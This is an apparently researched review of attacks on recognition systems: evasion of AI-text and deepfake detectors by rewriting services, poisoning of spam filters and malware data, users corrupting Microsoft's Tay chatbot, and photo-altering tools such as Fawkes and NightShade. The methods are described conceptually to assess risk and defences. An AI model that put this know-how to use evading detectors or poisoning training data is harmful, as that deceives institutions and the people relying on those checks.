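ATLAS also reflects its editors' priorities. About half of the 22 case studies it had by October 2023 concerned recognition systems, compared with only four of the 46 added since. The drop may reflect a change in what ATLAS covers rather than a loss of criminal interest in spam filters and face checks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a deliberate expansion to cover language models and AI agents, with help from banks and technology companies that were adopting them. Attackers may also have found easier targets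 than the model itself. In a MITRE talk titled *MITRE ATLAS*, Liaghati (2025) gave examples of recent attacks on the computing systems that host AI.

### Has anyone been harmed by an adversarial example?

The AI Incident Database (2026) collects reports of harm involving AI, whether or not anybody attacked the AI. It lists the Ahmedabad fraud as incident 1472, close to entries about faked nude images of schoolchildren, a deepfake of an Indian politician and a wrongful arrest in Maryland that began with a face recognition lead. Its page on *Facial recognition systems* includes the use of live face recognition by police in New Orleans. Researchers looking for attacks on recognition systems have to pick them out from many other kinds of harm.

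Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident in this database that stemmed from adversarial examples. The database has grown a great deal since their 2023 paper, and their search doesn't cover the newer entries. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 additions from November 2025 to January 2026, though some of the events were older. Deepfake fraud was so prominent among these additions that Atherton calls it "a default business model".

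Whether the finding still holds also depends on what counts as an adversarial example. ATLAS applies the term to the phishing pages with altered logos, so by its usage there has been at least one real incident. If the term covers only inputs calculated to exploit a model's weaknesses, none of the six incidents in the table clearly involves one.

Deepfakes are harder to classify. A face-swapping program is itself a trained model, so its output is calculated. But it is designed to produce a convincing likeness of the victim, which might fool a human checker too, while the attacks in the research literature usually exploit errors that a person wouldn't make. Training a face check to resist tiny calculated changes may therefore do nothing against a good likeness.

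### What practitioners say outsiders can do

Academic interest is a poor guide to how common these attacks are. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, which made up 5.7% of the 1,549 papers at the same conferences. Seventy-eight of them considered only deep learning, although many deployed systems also use simpler models and rules. Only three of the 88 gave the cost of an attack in money, and none of the three included labour.

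In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about how much access an attacker would have. They asked whether outsiders could see the training data, obtain the model, send it inputs and read its outputs, then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

White-box evasion would have been possible against only 4.1% of the respondents' systems, because few companies give outsiders the model. Black-box evasion would have been possible against 34.6%. A quarter of respondents said outsiders had no access at all.

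The number of queries matters too. The following table compares the respondents' limits with the fewest queries needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion:

| Queries an outsider could send | Respondents | Papers whose attack needed this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000, but limited | 1.1% | 0 |
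| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Most of the papers use query counts in a range where few companies set their limits. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, and about 29% allowed at least 100. A researcher who cut an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 could attack only another 5% or so of these systems. Setting a limit where none exists could protect many more, and Grosse and colleagues note that this is easy to do.

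Attackers can get around a per-account limit by buying more accounts. The survey covered only channels respondents knew about, so it would miss a leaked model or a stolen password.

Poisoning showed a similar gap between research and practice. In most of the papers Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data directly. More used some public data, which an attacker might be able to alter before the company collected it, but fewer than 11% took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources.

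These percentages describe AI projects in general. Only 13.7% of the respondents' companies worked in cybersecurity, while others made cars or provided healthcare. A spam filter has to process mail from strangers, whereas an internal tool that predicts when a machine needs repair can be closed to all outside inputs. The figures therefore probably understate attackers' access to the systems they attack most often. The respondents were also unpaid and largely from Europe and North America, and 70 of them left some questions blank.

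Respondents who knew more about AI security didn't restrict access significantly more than the others. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or type of application may matter more. If so, many systems are hard to attack only because their companies had no reason to open them to the public, and that protection could disappear when a system becomes a public service.

### Why there are so few reports

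An earlier survey by Grosse and others found only a few cases of evasion and poisoning in industry. Grosse and colleagues think limited access may partly explain the low number, since an attacker can't evade a model that accepts no outside inputs. The European Union's AI Act names both types of attack and requires measures against them "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification important because not every attack is possible against every system.

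Poor detection could also explain the small number of reports. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how detectable attacks would be. The answers centred on 50 but varied widely, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. Many practitioners may not have known whether they would notice an attack.

Even an operator who notices an attack may not identify the method, and one who identifies the method may have no duty to publish it. Suppose there were 1,000 evasion attacks of a certain kind. If operators noticed 10% of them, worked out the method in 20% of those cases and published 5% of the cases they understood, the expected number of public reports would be

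1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.

If the cases were independent, there would also be a 37% chance of no report. With rates of 50%, 50% and 20%, the same 1,000 attacks would produce about 50 reports. Nobody has good estimates of these rates, so we can't tell from an empty search result whether an attack is rare or whether operators seldom notice or describe it.

A lack of reports is more informative for some systems than for others. Thousands of successful thefts from bank accounts would be hard to hide, because the customers would probably complain. Most people who receive spam that got past a filter delete it and tell nobody. Even a reported theft shows only that a check failed. To find out whether the thief used a face swap, a forged document or a calculated change to the picture, the bank would have to keep what the thief submitted and examine it.

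## Detectors of machine-made text, images and voices

A detector of machine-made material can become less accurate even if nobody is trying to evade it. Face-swapping programs, the language models that write essays, and the generators that make pictures, videos and voices all improve as their makers release new versions.

Detectors can fail when a newer generator leaves traces they haven't learned to recognise, or when someone deliberately disguises the material. Vendors can prepare for new generators by collecting samples as soon as one comes out and retraining on them. Disguises are harder to prepare for, because an evader can check an essay against the retrained detector and change it again.

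### How the detectors work and who uses them

Language models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so their text tends to be more predictable than a person's. The simplest text detectors measure this predictability directly, according to *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026). Some newer ones compare probabilities in more elaborate ways, such as across two language models. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human-written and machine-written text. Image, video and voice detectors are mostly classifiers too. Some video detectors judge frames one at a time, while others also use the changes between frames. The vendor or customer sets a threshold for the detector's score, as with a spam filter.

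Schools and universities use text detectors heavily. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (July 2023) reported that Turnitin, which also checks student work for plagiarism, had examined 65 million essays for AI writing in three months. Academic publishers worry about machine-written papers, and journalists and social networks need to know whether a video is real. Banks and other companies face faked callers and faked identity checks. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, cite a video-call impersonation that cost a multinational firm tens of millions of dollars.

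### The detector OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released a free text detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy". OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the detector caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, a teacher who checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, would have caught 26 of the machine-written essays and wrongly flagged 81 of the others, so about three-quarters of the accused students would have been innocent.

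OpenAI measured these rates on a "challenge set", so the detector may have done better on ordinary essays. The company had trained it on text from many language models, and it was more reliable than OpenAI's previous detector on text from recent models. OpenAI said that developers could retrain such detectors after successful attacks, but that it was unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long term.

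### Independent tests of commercial text detectors

Commercial detectors now do far better on undisguised text. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and reviews, and had four language models write matching ones. They tested three leading commercial detectors, then ran the machine-written passages through a service that rewrites text to make it look human.

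Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on text from three newer language models. Each model wrote some passages from a short, plain request and others in imitation of a particular author, after seeing five samples of that author's work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model revise the abstracts of 642 published papers or write new ones, then put the results through a different rewriting service from the one Jabarian and Imas used.

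| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0–2% | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0–2% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
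| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 3% | 97–99% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | 96% |

The ranges cover different types of text, language models or periods. In the study by Karr and colleagues, the human texts date from 2013 to 2015, the plain AI texts are the newly written abstracts, and the disguised texts include both newly written and revised abstracts.

These tests can separate the effect of newer language models from the effect of disguise because the same models produced both the plain and the disguised text. Epoch AI's detectors almost always caught the newer models' plain writing, and the jump in misses came from imitation. Scientific writing was the hardest type to detect, with 24% to 29% of imitations getting through. The results for plain text also suggest that the mathematical ceiling on detection, which falls as machine text becomes more like human text,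 is not yet a serious limit for such text.

Jabarian and Imas's test used the threshold that worked best for each detector on each type of text, which gave the detectors some advantage. A customer would need a similar collection of labelled passages to find those thresholds. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all text, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages written by one model, compared with at most 4% at its best thresholds.

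Results also vary widely between products. University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test of five commercial detectors on about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT existed, and on machine-written versions of those papers. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two detectors did well at first, but their reliability fell sharply when the language model used more complex vocabulary.

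### Why the tests of rewriting services disagree

Pangram caught at least 95% of rewritten passages in one test and less than 4% in another. The threshold probably doesn't explain much of this difference. In the test by Karr and colleagues, rewriting reduced Pangram's average score on recent abstracts to 0.03 or 0.04 out of 1, so a moderately lower threshold would have changed the result little. The tests used different rewriting services, versions of Pangram and kinds of writing, any of which could matter.

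Pangram's success against one evasion service is limited reassurance, because a student who wants to evade detection needs only one that works. In a smaller test, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that rewriting was effective. Three detectors that had done well on plain text scored between 52% and 71% on text that a tool had paraphrased to sound human.

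However, rewriting can spoil the text, much as disguising a phishing page can make it less convincing. In one example reproduced by Jabarian and Imas, a language model wrote a news story about a bill that failed in a state senate vote, and the rewritten version attributed the outcome to "a recent court loss". A student who submitted this might get past the detector but lose marks for the mistake. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether their rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, so some that evaded detection may have been useless as abstracts.

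### How vendors have responded

Turnitin has added a defence roughly every year. According to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025), Turnitin launched AI detection in February 2023, then added detection of AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and a controlled writing environment in May 2025. In August 2025, Turnitin (2025) announced that its software could also detect text altered by rewriting services.

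A university can recheck an old essay with a better detector, when the student can no longer change it. After Turnitin updated its AI detection, for example, teachers who wanted the new detection applied to essays checked before 27 August had to resubmit them, according to the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025). Someone who uses a rewriting service therefore has to worry about future detectors as well as the current one. Spam filters lack this advantage because a spam message has its effect on the day it arrives.

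No independent test of Turnitin's addition appears to have been published. The closest is Lucky Atamhenwan's 2026 study of 81 essays, reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Atamhenwan is an academic who also founded an AI company. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but it often overestimated the share of AI writing in essays that contained a little and underestimated it in those that contained a lot. The essays were human writing, AI writing or mixtures of the two, so the study didn't test detection of rewritten text.

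Pangram says it handles the two causes of failure, new generators and rewriting services, differently. It automatically collects text from the latest language models so that it can begin training as soon as a new model is released. It also says it has internal models that catch the output of rewriting services almost perfectly, but it doesn't sell them because they flag more human writing as machine-made. Outsiders can't check the claim about these internal models. If it is true, the company could catch more evasion today by accepting more false accusations.

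### Deepfakes collected online

Detectors of images, video and voices have more trouble with new generators than the best text detectors do. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested image, video and voice detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used by journalists and fact-checkers. The collection contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites.

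Chandra and colleagues compared open-source detectors' AUROC scores on this material with their scores on earlier benchmarks. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. They report that scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual video scores they list imply a fall of about 41%. A 50% fall from a perfect score leaves a detector no better than guessing. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

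Commercial detectors did better, and the best of the 22 tested had an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. They estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90%, but their own analysts could look up where a video came from, while the detectors had only the file.

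The open-source detectors made up much of the difference when the researchers retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best reached 75% on video and 86% on audio, close to the commercial products. Vendors' advantage may therefore come largely from more recent training data.

Researchers who test detectors on material from the internet can't fully separate failures caused by new generators from those caused by deliberate evasion, because they don't know what the makers intended. Two open-source video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technology behind many recent generators. Retraining shrank the difference to 5.4%, which suggests that new generators caused some of the failures. Background music raised the miss rate of retrained audio detectors on fakes by 26%, but someone might add music either to fool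 a detector or to make a clip more enjoyable.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors. A detector that can't handle poor quality will fail both when an evader deliberately degrades a video and when a social network compresses an uploaded one.

### New generators without evasion

To isolate the effect of newer generators, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made their own fakes in *DF26*. They used seven recent video generators to produce 2,420 clips of people speaking, matched to 271 real clips, and made no attempt to evade detection. Nine open-source detectors had AUROC scores between 76 and 94 out of 100 on an earlier benchmark, but between 44 and 70 on these clips.

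All nine detectors were trained on a collection of faked faces published in 2019. The researchers retrained the best one on clips from one new generator and tested it on others. Its scores for three commercial generators rose to at least 93, so outdated training data explained much of the failure. But its score for a fourth hardly changed, and retraining on clips from a different generator lowered its average score. A vendor may therefore need samples from many generators. The study did not include commercial detectors, which may already have been trained on such samples.

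People also struggled. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of the fakes from short, silent clips. They called only 24% of real clips fake, whereas people who were guessing would have flagged real and fake clips equally often. Shykula and colleagues therefore understate the result when they describe it as barely above chance. But the volunteers flagged only 25.2% of the fakes from one generator, so they apparently couldn't tell its clips from real ones. Some detectors did fairly well on the same clips, so they must have used traces that people don't see.

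In a more recent test, VendorBench-100, Deshmukh and colleagues ran five commercial detectors at a standard threshold on 100 images, many of them made with recent tools. Neural Defend caught 99% of the fakes but wrongly flagged three of the 21 real photographs. The other four caught between 25% and 84% of the fakes, and three of them flagged no real photographs. Two of those three caught only 30% and 35% of the fakes but usually scored fakes higher than real photographs, with AUROCs of at least 0.90, so a lower threshold would have caught more.

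The researchers chose these images to be difficult, and most were small, so the figures don't predict results on ordinary pictures. The perfect scores on real photographs are weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 13% of them would still flag none of the 21 about one time in 20. The collection also mixes new generators with small edits and heavy compression, so we can't tell which of them caused a particular failure.

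### How false accusations limit detectors

False positives can be harder to correct in AI-text detection than in spam filtering. A recipient can move a genuine email out of the spam folder with one click, but a student accused of cheating may have no way to prove who wrote an essay. Even a suspicion of using AI can damage a researcher's career, according to the University of Florida.

Small error rates add up when institutions check everything. Suppose a student writes 40 essays during a degree and the detector has a 1% false positive rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

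1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

At a rate of 0.1%, it would be about 4%. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a detector that misjudges one essay may misjudge others in the same style. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but those who did might get several, which could look like stronger evidence against them.

Detectors may be more likely to wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers, but cautions that this result may not apply to current products. Park and colleagues tested 13 open-source detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the manuscripts, and six flagged at least 88%. Professional human editing raised one detector's false positive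 rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. The test included no machine-written text, so it doesn't show whether the four detectors that flagged fewer than 1% would catch any.

AI-assisted editing makes it harder to say what counts as a false accusation. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Detectors could therefore be far more likely to flag a student who used this kind of help, which some universities allow, than one who had AI write the whole essay and then used an effective rewriting service.

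The detectors also flagged 9% to 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of these flags are probably correct, because the detectors flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Many of the later authors may have used AI.

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution should decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then compare how much machine-written text each detector misses within that limit. With false positives capped at 1%, GPTZero missed at most 3% of plain machine-written passages, but with a 0.5% cap it missed all of them. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.7% across a wide range of thresholds, so the only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing. Pangram met the stricter cap and still missed less than 1% of the passages.

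Turnitin also accepts some misses to protect honest students. It told Times Higher Education that it aims to keep false positives below 1% and doesn't report AI writing when its estimate is under 20%. Some universities still consider the tool too risky. The University of Waterloo announced in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* that it would stop using the tool in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English.

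Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories as well as detector scores. Pangram offers a tool that shows whether someone typed a document or pasted in much of it. Students have to let others see how they work, but an honest student then has evidence to show if a detector wrongly flags their work.

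## Poisoned training data and altered photographs

The companies that make AI-text detectors, spam filters and malware scanners all retrain them on new samples, some of which come from attackers. Far fewer poisoning attacks than evasion attacks have been publicly documented. A larger share of poisoning attacks may also go unrecorded, because the mistakes appear some time after the bad data goes in, and few operators could trace them back to particular examples.

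### Early tests on word-counting filters

In the early 2000s, the email industry argued about whether spammers could poison Bayesian filters, which judge messages by counting words. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that opinions matched commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

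In 2004, Graham-Cumming tried two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter. The first padded spam with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. For the second, Graham-Cumming sent one user 10,000 padded messages, each with a hidden image that revealed whether it had arrived, and used the results to find a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. The attack worked, but it was impractical because the words a filter treats as innocent differ from user to user. A spammer with a million addresses might have to send 10 billion test messages. Email programs could also cut off the feedback by not loading remote images.

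Despite the name "Bayesian poisoning", both attacks were evasion, because they changed the spam and left POPFile's training data alone. Graham-Cumming also describes a test of actual poisoning from the same year, in which Henry Stern and two colleagues added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. In one trial, the share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 16% to 33%, the same kind of damage that "meeting" and "agenda" caused in the invented example.

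In 2006 Graham-Cumming flooded a spam filter with junk messages. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. Each junk message contained one meaningless word, which slightly reduced the weight of all the genuine spam words. After 341,700 junk messages, 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through, compared with about seven before, or one extra delivery for roughly every 3,600 junk messages. Sending ordinary spam would have worked better, because at the filter's original miss rate of 0.2%, about 680 of 341,700 messages would have reached the inbox.

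### False reports to Gmail

POPFile learned from one person's mail, so poisoning it would have affected only that person. A successful attack on a large email provider's filter is far more valuable because the filter learns from all the provider's users.

In a 2018 account of attacks on Google, Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as wanted mail. Google saw at least four such large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that spammers try to poison filters, since Google could see the reports arriving and honest users have little reason to mark spam as wanted in bulk. But Bursztein didn't disclose whether any of the attempts changed the filter or how much extra spam people received. Google is also the only source for these attempts, and it could count only the ones it noticed.

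Bursztein recommends three countermeasures to anyone running such a system but doesn't describe exactly how Gmail applies them. One is to limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or network addresses. Suppose 100,000 honest users each submit two reports, while a spammer with 1,000 accounts submits 1,000 from each. The spammer then supplies 83% of the reports. If the provider counts at most five reports per account, the spammer's share falls to about 2%. The cap makes poisoning more expensive but doesn't rule it out, since the spammer could get back to half with 40,000 accounts, which would cost $4,000 at 10 cents each.

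The provider can also compare each newly trained model with the old one before relying on it. In a "dark launch", for example, both models classify the same live mail, but the provider acts only on the old model's results. If the results differ greatly, staff still have to find out whether the cause is poisoning or a real change in spam. An attacker who shifts the model a little at a time might never cause a large difference.

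Bursztein's remaining safeguard is a trusted test set of known attacks and normal content, which a new model has to classify correctly before it goes into service. This should stop a model that has become worse at catching familiar spam. It offers less protection against a spammer who is poisoning the filter to let a future campaign through, because the test set will contain no examples of that campaign.

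False feedback can also hurt a third party. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores. Bursztein advises operators not to let user reports trigger penalties directly, and not to assume that whoever benefits from fake activity is responsible for it. Google had often seen attackers buy fake approval for strangers' content, either to hide their own content or to get the strangers punished.

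### Doctored files and a chatbot

Antivirus companies learn from files that anyone can upload to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal. According to the *Case Studies Page*, Christiaan Beek of McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many variants in a short period. They shared 74% to 98% of their code and had the same creation time. An automatic tool had produced them from a single original. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies still began to classify them as that ransomware.

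The uploads and the companies' labels are well documented, but the evidence of poisoning is weaker. The catalogue states that the files poisoned the data that models learn from, but it reports no measurements of any model before and after the uploads. The uploader's motive is also unknown, and someone testing which variants the scanners would recognise could have left much the same record. Labelling a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware also does little harm unless it leads a product to block harmless files or miss working malware.

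In August 2015, Reuters reported that two unnamed former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of secretly doctoring harmless files to look malicious so that rivals' products would block the genuine versions. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. Even if the allegation is true, the doctored files may have misled rivals' analysts or put false entries in lists of known malware without corrupting a trained model.

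Microsoft's Tay is the most famous case, although it was a chatbot and not a recognition system. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting offensive messages. The *Case Studies Page* attributes the messages to users who coordinated to exploit the way Tay learned from conversations. Both the hostile campaign and its result were public, so this is the firmest example here of users deliberately corrupting a deployed system's behaviour. It is less clear how much of this was poisoning, because a chatbot can also produce an offensive post by repeating what a user has just typed, without learning anything, and the *Case Studies Page* doesn't separate the two.

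### Photographs that mislead face recognition

In all these cases, the poisoner attacked a service that other people relied on. Some researchers have instead built poisoning tools that the public can use to protect themselves from systems that use their pictures without permission. Clearview AI, for example, collected more than three billion photographs from the web to build a face recognition service.

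A face recognition service uses a model to turn each face into a list of numbers. It stores the lists for photographs of known people and identifies a new face by finding the closest match. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed Fawkes to spoil the stored lists. Before posting a photograph, the user runs it through Fawkes, which makes barely noticeable changes that move the numbers towards those of a different face. If a security camera later photographs the user, the picture gives the user's true numbers, which do not match the stored ones. LowKey, an academic tool from 2021, works on a similar principle.

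Fawkes looked very strong at first. The University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* reported that it was nearly 100% effective against recognition models from Amazon, Microsoft and others. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021.

### The advantage of moving last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no tool of this kind can give lasting protection. Once a company has copied an altered photograph from the web, the user can't change that copy, and the company can keep it for years and try each new model on it. Old photographs remain useful because adult faces change slowly, and a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30. The alteration has to defeat every model the company might use in that time, because the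 company needs only one that works.

If each year brought an independent 20% chance of a model that could see through the alteration, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Better tools for altering photographs don't solve the problem, because a company that has learned to read altered photographs from 2020 can use those and ignore newer ones that it can't read yet. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race, in which each new defence would be followed by a new attack, because the new attack can't change the old photographs.

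In evasion, by contrast, the attacker acts last. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, gave the student newspaper Chicago Maroon the example of someone who knows that an airport uses face recognition and can arrive each year in a better mask.

The argument should also reassure Gmail's engineers somewhat, since they can discard suspicious reports and retrain. But a spammer may need the poison to work for only a few days, until the campaign ends, while someone hiding from face recognition may need it to work for decades.

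Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person altered all of their "posted" photographs, and the model then had to recognise them in unaltered ones. An ordinary model called WebFace misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55% to 77% of the time, so the tools could work. The results for other models varied:

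| Model | Fawkes, 2020 version | Fawkes, April 2021 version | LowKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| WebFace, retrained on altered photographs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP (January 2021), adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A company that knew about the tools could retrain its model to recognise their users, as the researchers did. They ran other people's photographs through Fawkes and LowKey, then trained the model to give the altered and original versions similar numbers. Afterwards, the model recognised users of the tools as reliably as it recognised everyone else. Anyone could use the tools, and the researchers didn't need to know how they worked.

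A company that did not know about Fawkes could also have defeated it by switching to MagFace. This result only indirectly supports the claim that waiting for newer models works, because MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes. The evidence against LowKey is weaker still, since it comes from one adapted model, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no face recognition service built that way. Their tests on ordinary object recognition showed more clearly that alterations become less effective over time. Alterations calculated on models from around 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

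Updating Fawkes didn't protect its early users. When half of a person's photographs carried the old alteration and half the new one, Celeb1M misidentified the person only 6% of the time, compared with 100% when all of them carried the new one. A single unaltered photograph also greatly weakened the protection. Most people already have unaltered photographs online, and a company could choose to use only pictures from before the first such tools appeared.

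A company might hesitate to adopt a more resistant model if it made more mistakes on people with unaltered pictures. The researchers avoided those extra mistakes by running the resistant model only when MagFace, the more accurate model, had low confidence, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

These experiments used tidy collections of photographs, with one person at a time trying to avoid recognition, which may have made people easier to identify. But they counted only the model's first guess, and police might accept a list of 50 candidates, which could still include someone the first guess missed. The experiments also don't show that Clearview or any other company has retrained its models to defeat these tools.

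### The tool makers' reply

In 2020, Clearview's chief executive suggested that the company could use Fawkes to make its model better at identifying people in altered photographs. Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied that such training "does not work against a poisoning attack", because the model would have no information about which of a person's photographs were altered. The later experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had altered the training photographs themselves and knew which ones they had changed.

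Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan, who led the project, gave the *Chicago Maroon* a more modest defence. They accepted that a new model could always beat their latest alteration, but said that Fawkes raised the other side's costs and that progress needed imperfect ideas. The argument about costs partly holds for a small operator who uses an old model and never updates it. It is weaker for a large company, which can retrain one model and use it on everybody's photographs, so Fawkes would add very little to the cost per person.

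Wenger, who worked on Fawkes, said that Microsoft's Azure service had suddenly become able to recognise people despite the tool and that the team never learned why, according to NDTV. The team updated Fawkes until it fooled Azure again, and Wenger called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race". But the update could help only with photographs that users had not yet posted.

In *SoK*, Wenger, Shan and colleagues surveyed more than a dozen tools against face recognition and came close to their critics' position. They found that no existing tool gave strong, lasting protection, and agreed that a company can attack a stored photograph as many times as it likes and needs to succeed only once. They still saw promise in corrupting the stored lists if people could do it consistently, and suggested that social networks might protect photographs better than individuals can, partly by making mass copying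 harder. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues saw legislation as the only real hope.

The two groups disagree more about whether to offer the tools in the meantime. Any protection helps people who would have posted their photographs anyway, but those who post them only because of Fawkes may end up with less privacy than before. This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn of a false sense of security. Fawkes is still free to download, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*.

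### Similar protections for artists

Artists face the same problem when AI companies train image generators on their work. Two tools, Glaze and NightShade, add faint distortions to a picture before the artist posts it. Glaze makes it harder for a model to learn the artist's style, and NightShade is meant to make the model associate the style with unrelated things. People have downloaded the tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*.

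*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model trainer could remove these distortions. Like the Fawkes experiment, the attack exploited the fact that a protection tool released to the public is also available to model trainers. The researchers used pairs of original and protected pictures to train a model to recognise the distortion and subtract it. The University of Cambridge reported that the model detected NightShade's protection with 99.98% accuracy in their tests.

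Keeping a tool's workings secret might prevent this attack, but possibly not others. *LightShed* needs examples from each tool, whereas *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes cleaning protected pictures with general-purpose image models not trained for the task. Artists can protect new pictures more strongly, but pictures already in a company's collection keep their old protection.

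Neither study shows that AI companies are stripping protection from artists' work. The *LightShed* researchers said they published their findings to warn artists and encourage better tools, and they share their code only on request and for research.

### Attacks on the choice of what to relearn

Antivirus companies can't manually check every new file before retraining a malware detector. One solution is a drift detector, a second model that flags the files least like the existing training data. Analysts check those files, and the company adds them to the next round of training. An attacker then has to make malware that the main model classifies as harmless and the drift detector doesn't flag.

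*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulated attacks on such a pair, using one public collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. The imaginary company checked the 500 most unusual files from a month's supply, about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android ones. The attacker knew a tenth of the company's original training data and used models trained on that tenth to prepare transfer attacks.

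To poison the main model, the attacker added a pattern to harmless files and let the company train on them with correct labels. The model could then learn to associate the pattern with harmless files, and the attacker would add it to malware. Under the tightest limit on changes to the Android files, 4,000 poisoned files raised the model's miss rate on altered malware from 72% to 88%. Under looser limits, the altered malware also evaded almost every unpoisoned model, so poisoning could increase the miss rate only slightly.

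The drift detector made the results less predictable. For some designs, adding more poisoned files made the whole attack less successful. These designs compress each file's description into a few numbers from which it must be possible to reconstruct the description. With more poisoned files, the model ran out of room to tell them apart near the typical harmless file, so it moved files with the pattern further away, where they looked more unusual. In evasion attacks without poisoning, larger changes could also backfire by making the malware unlike anything the drift detector was trained on.

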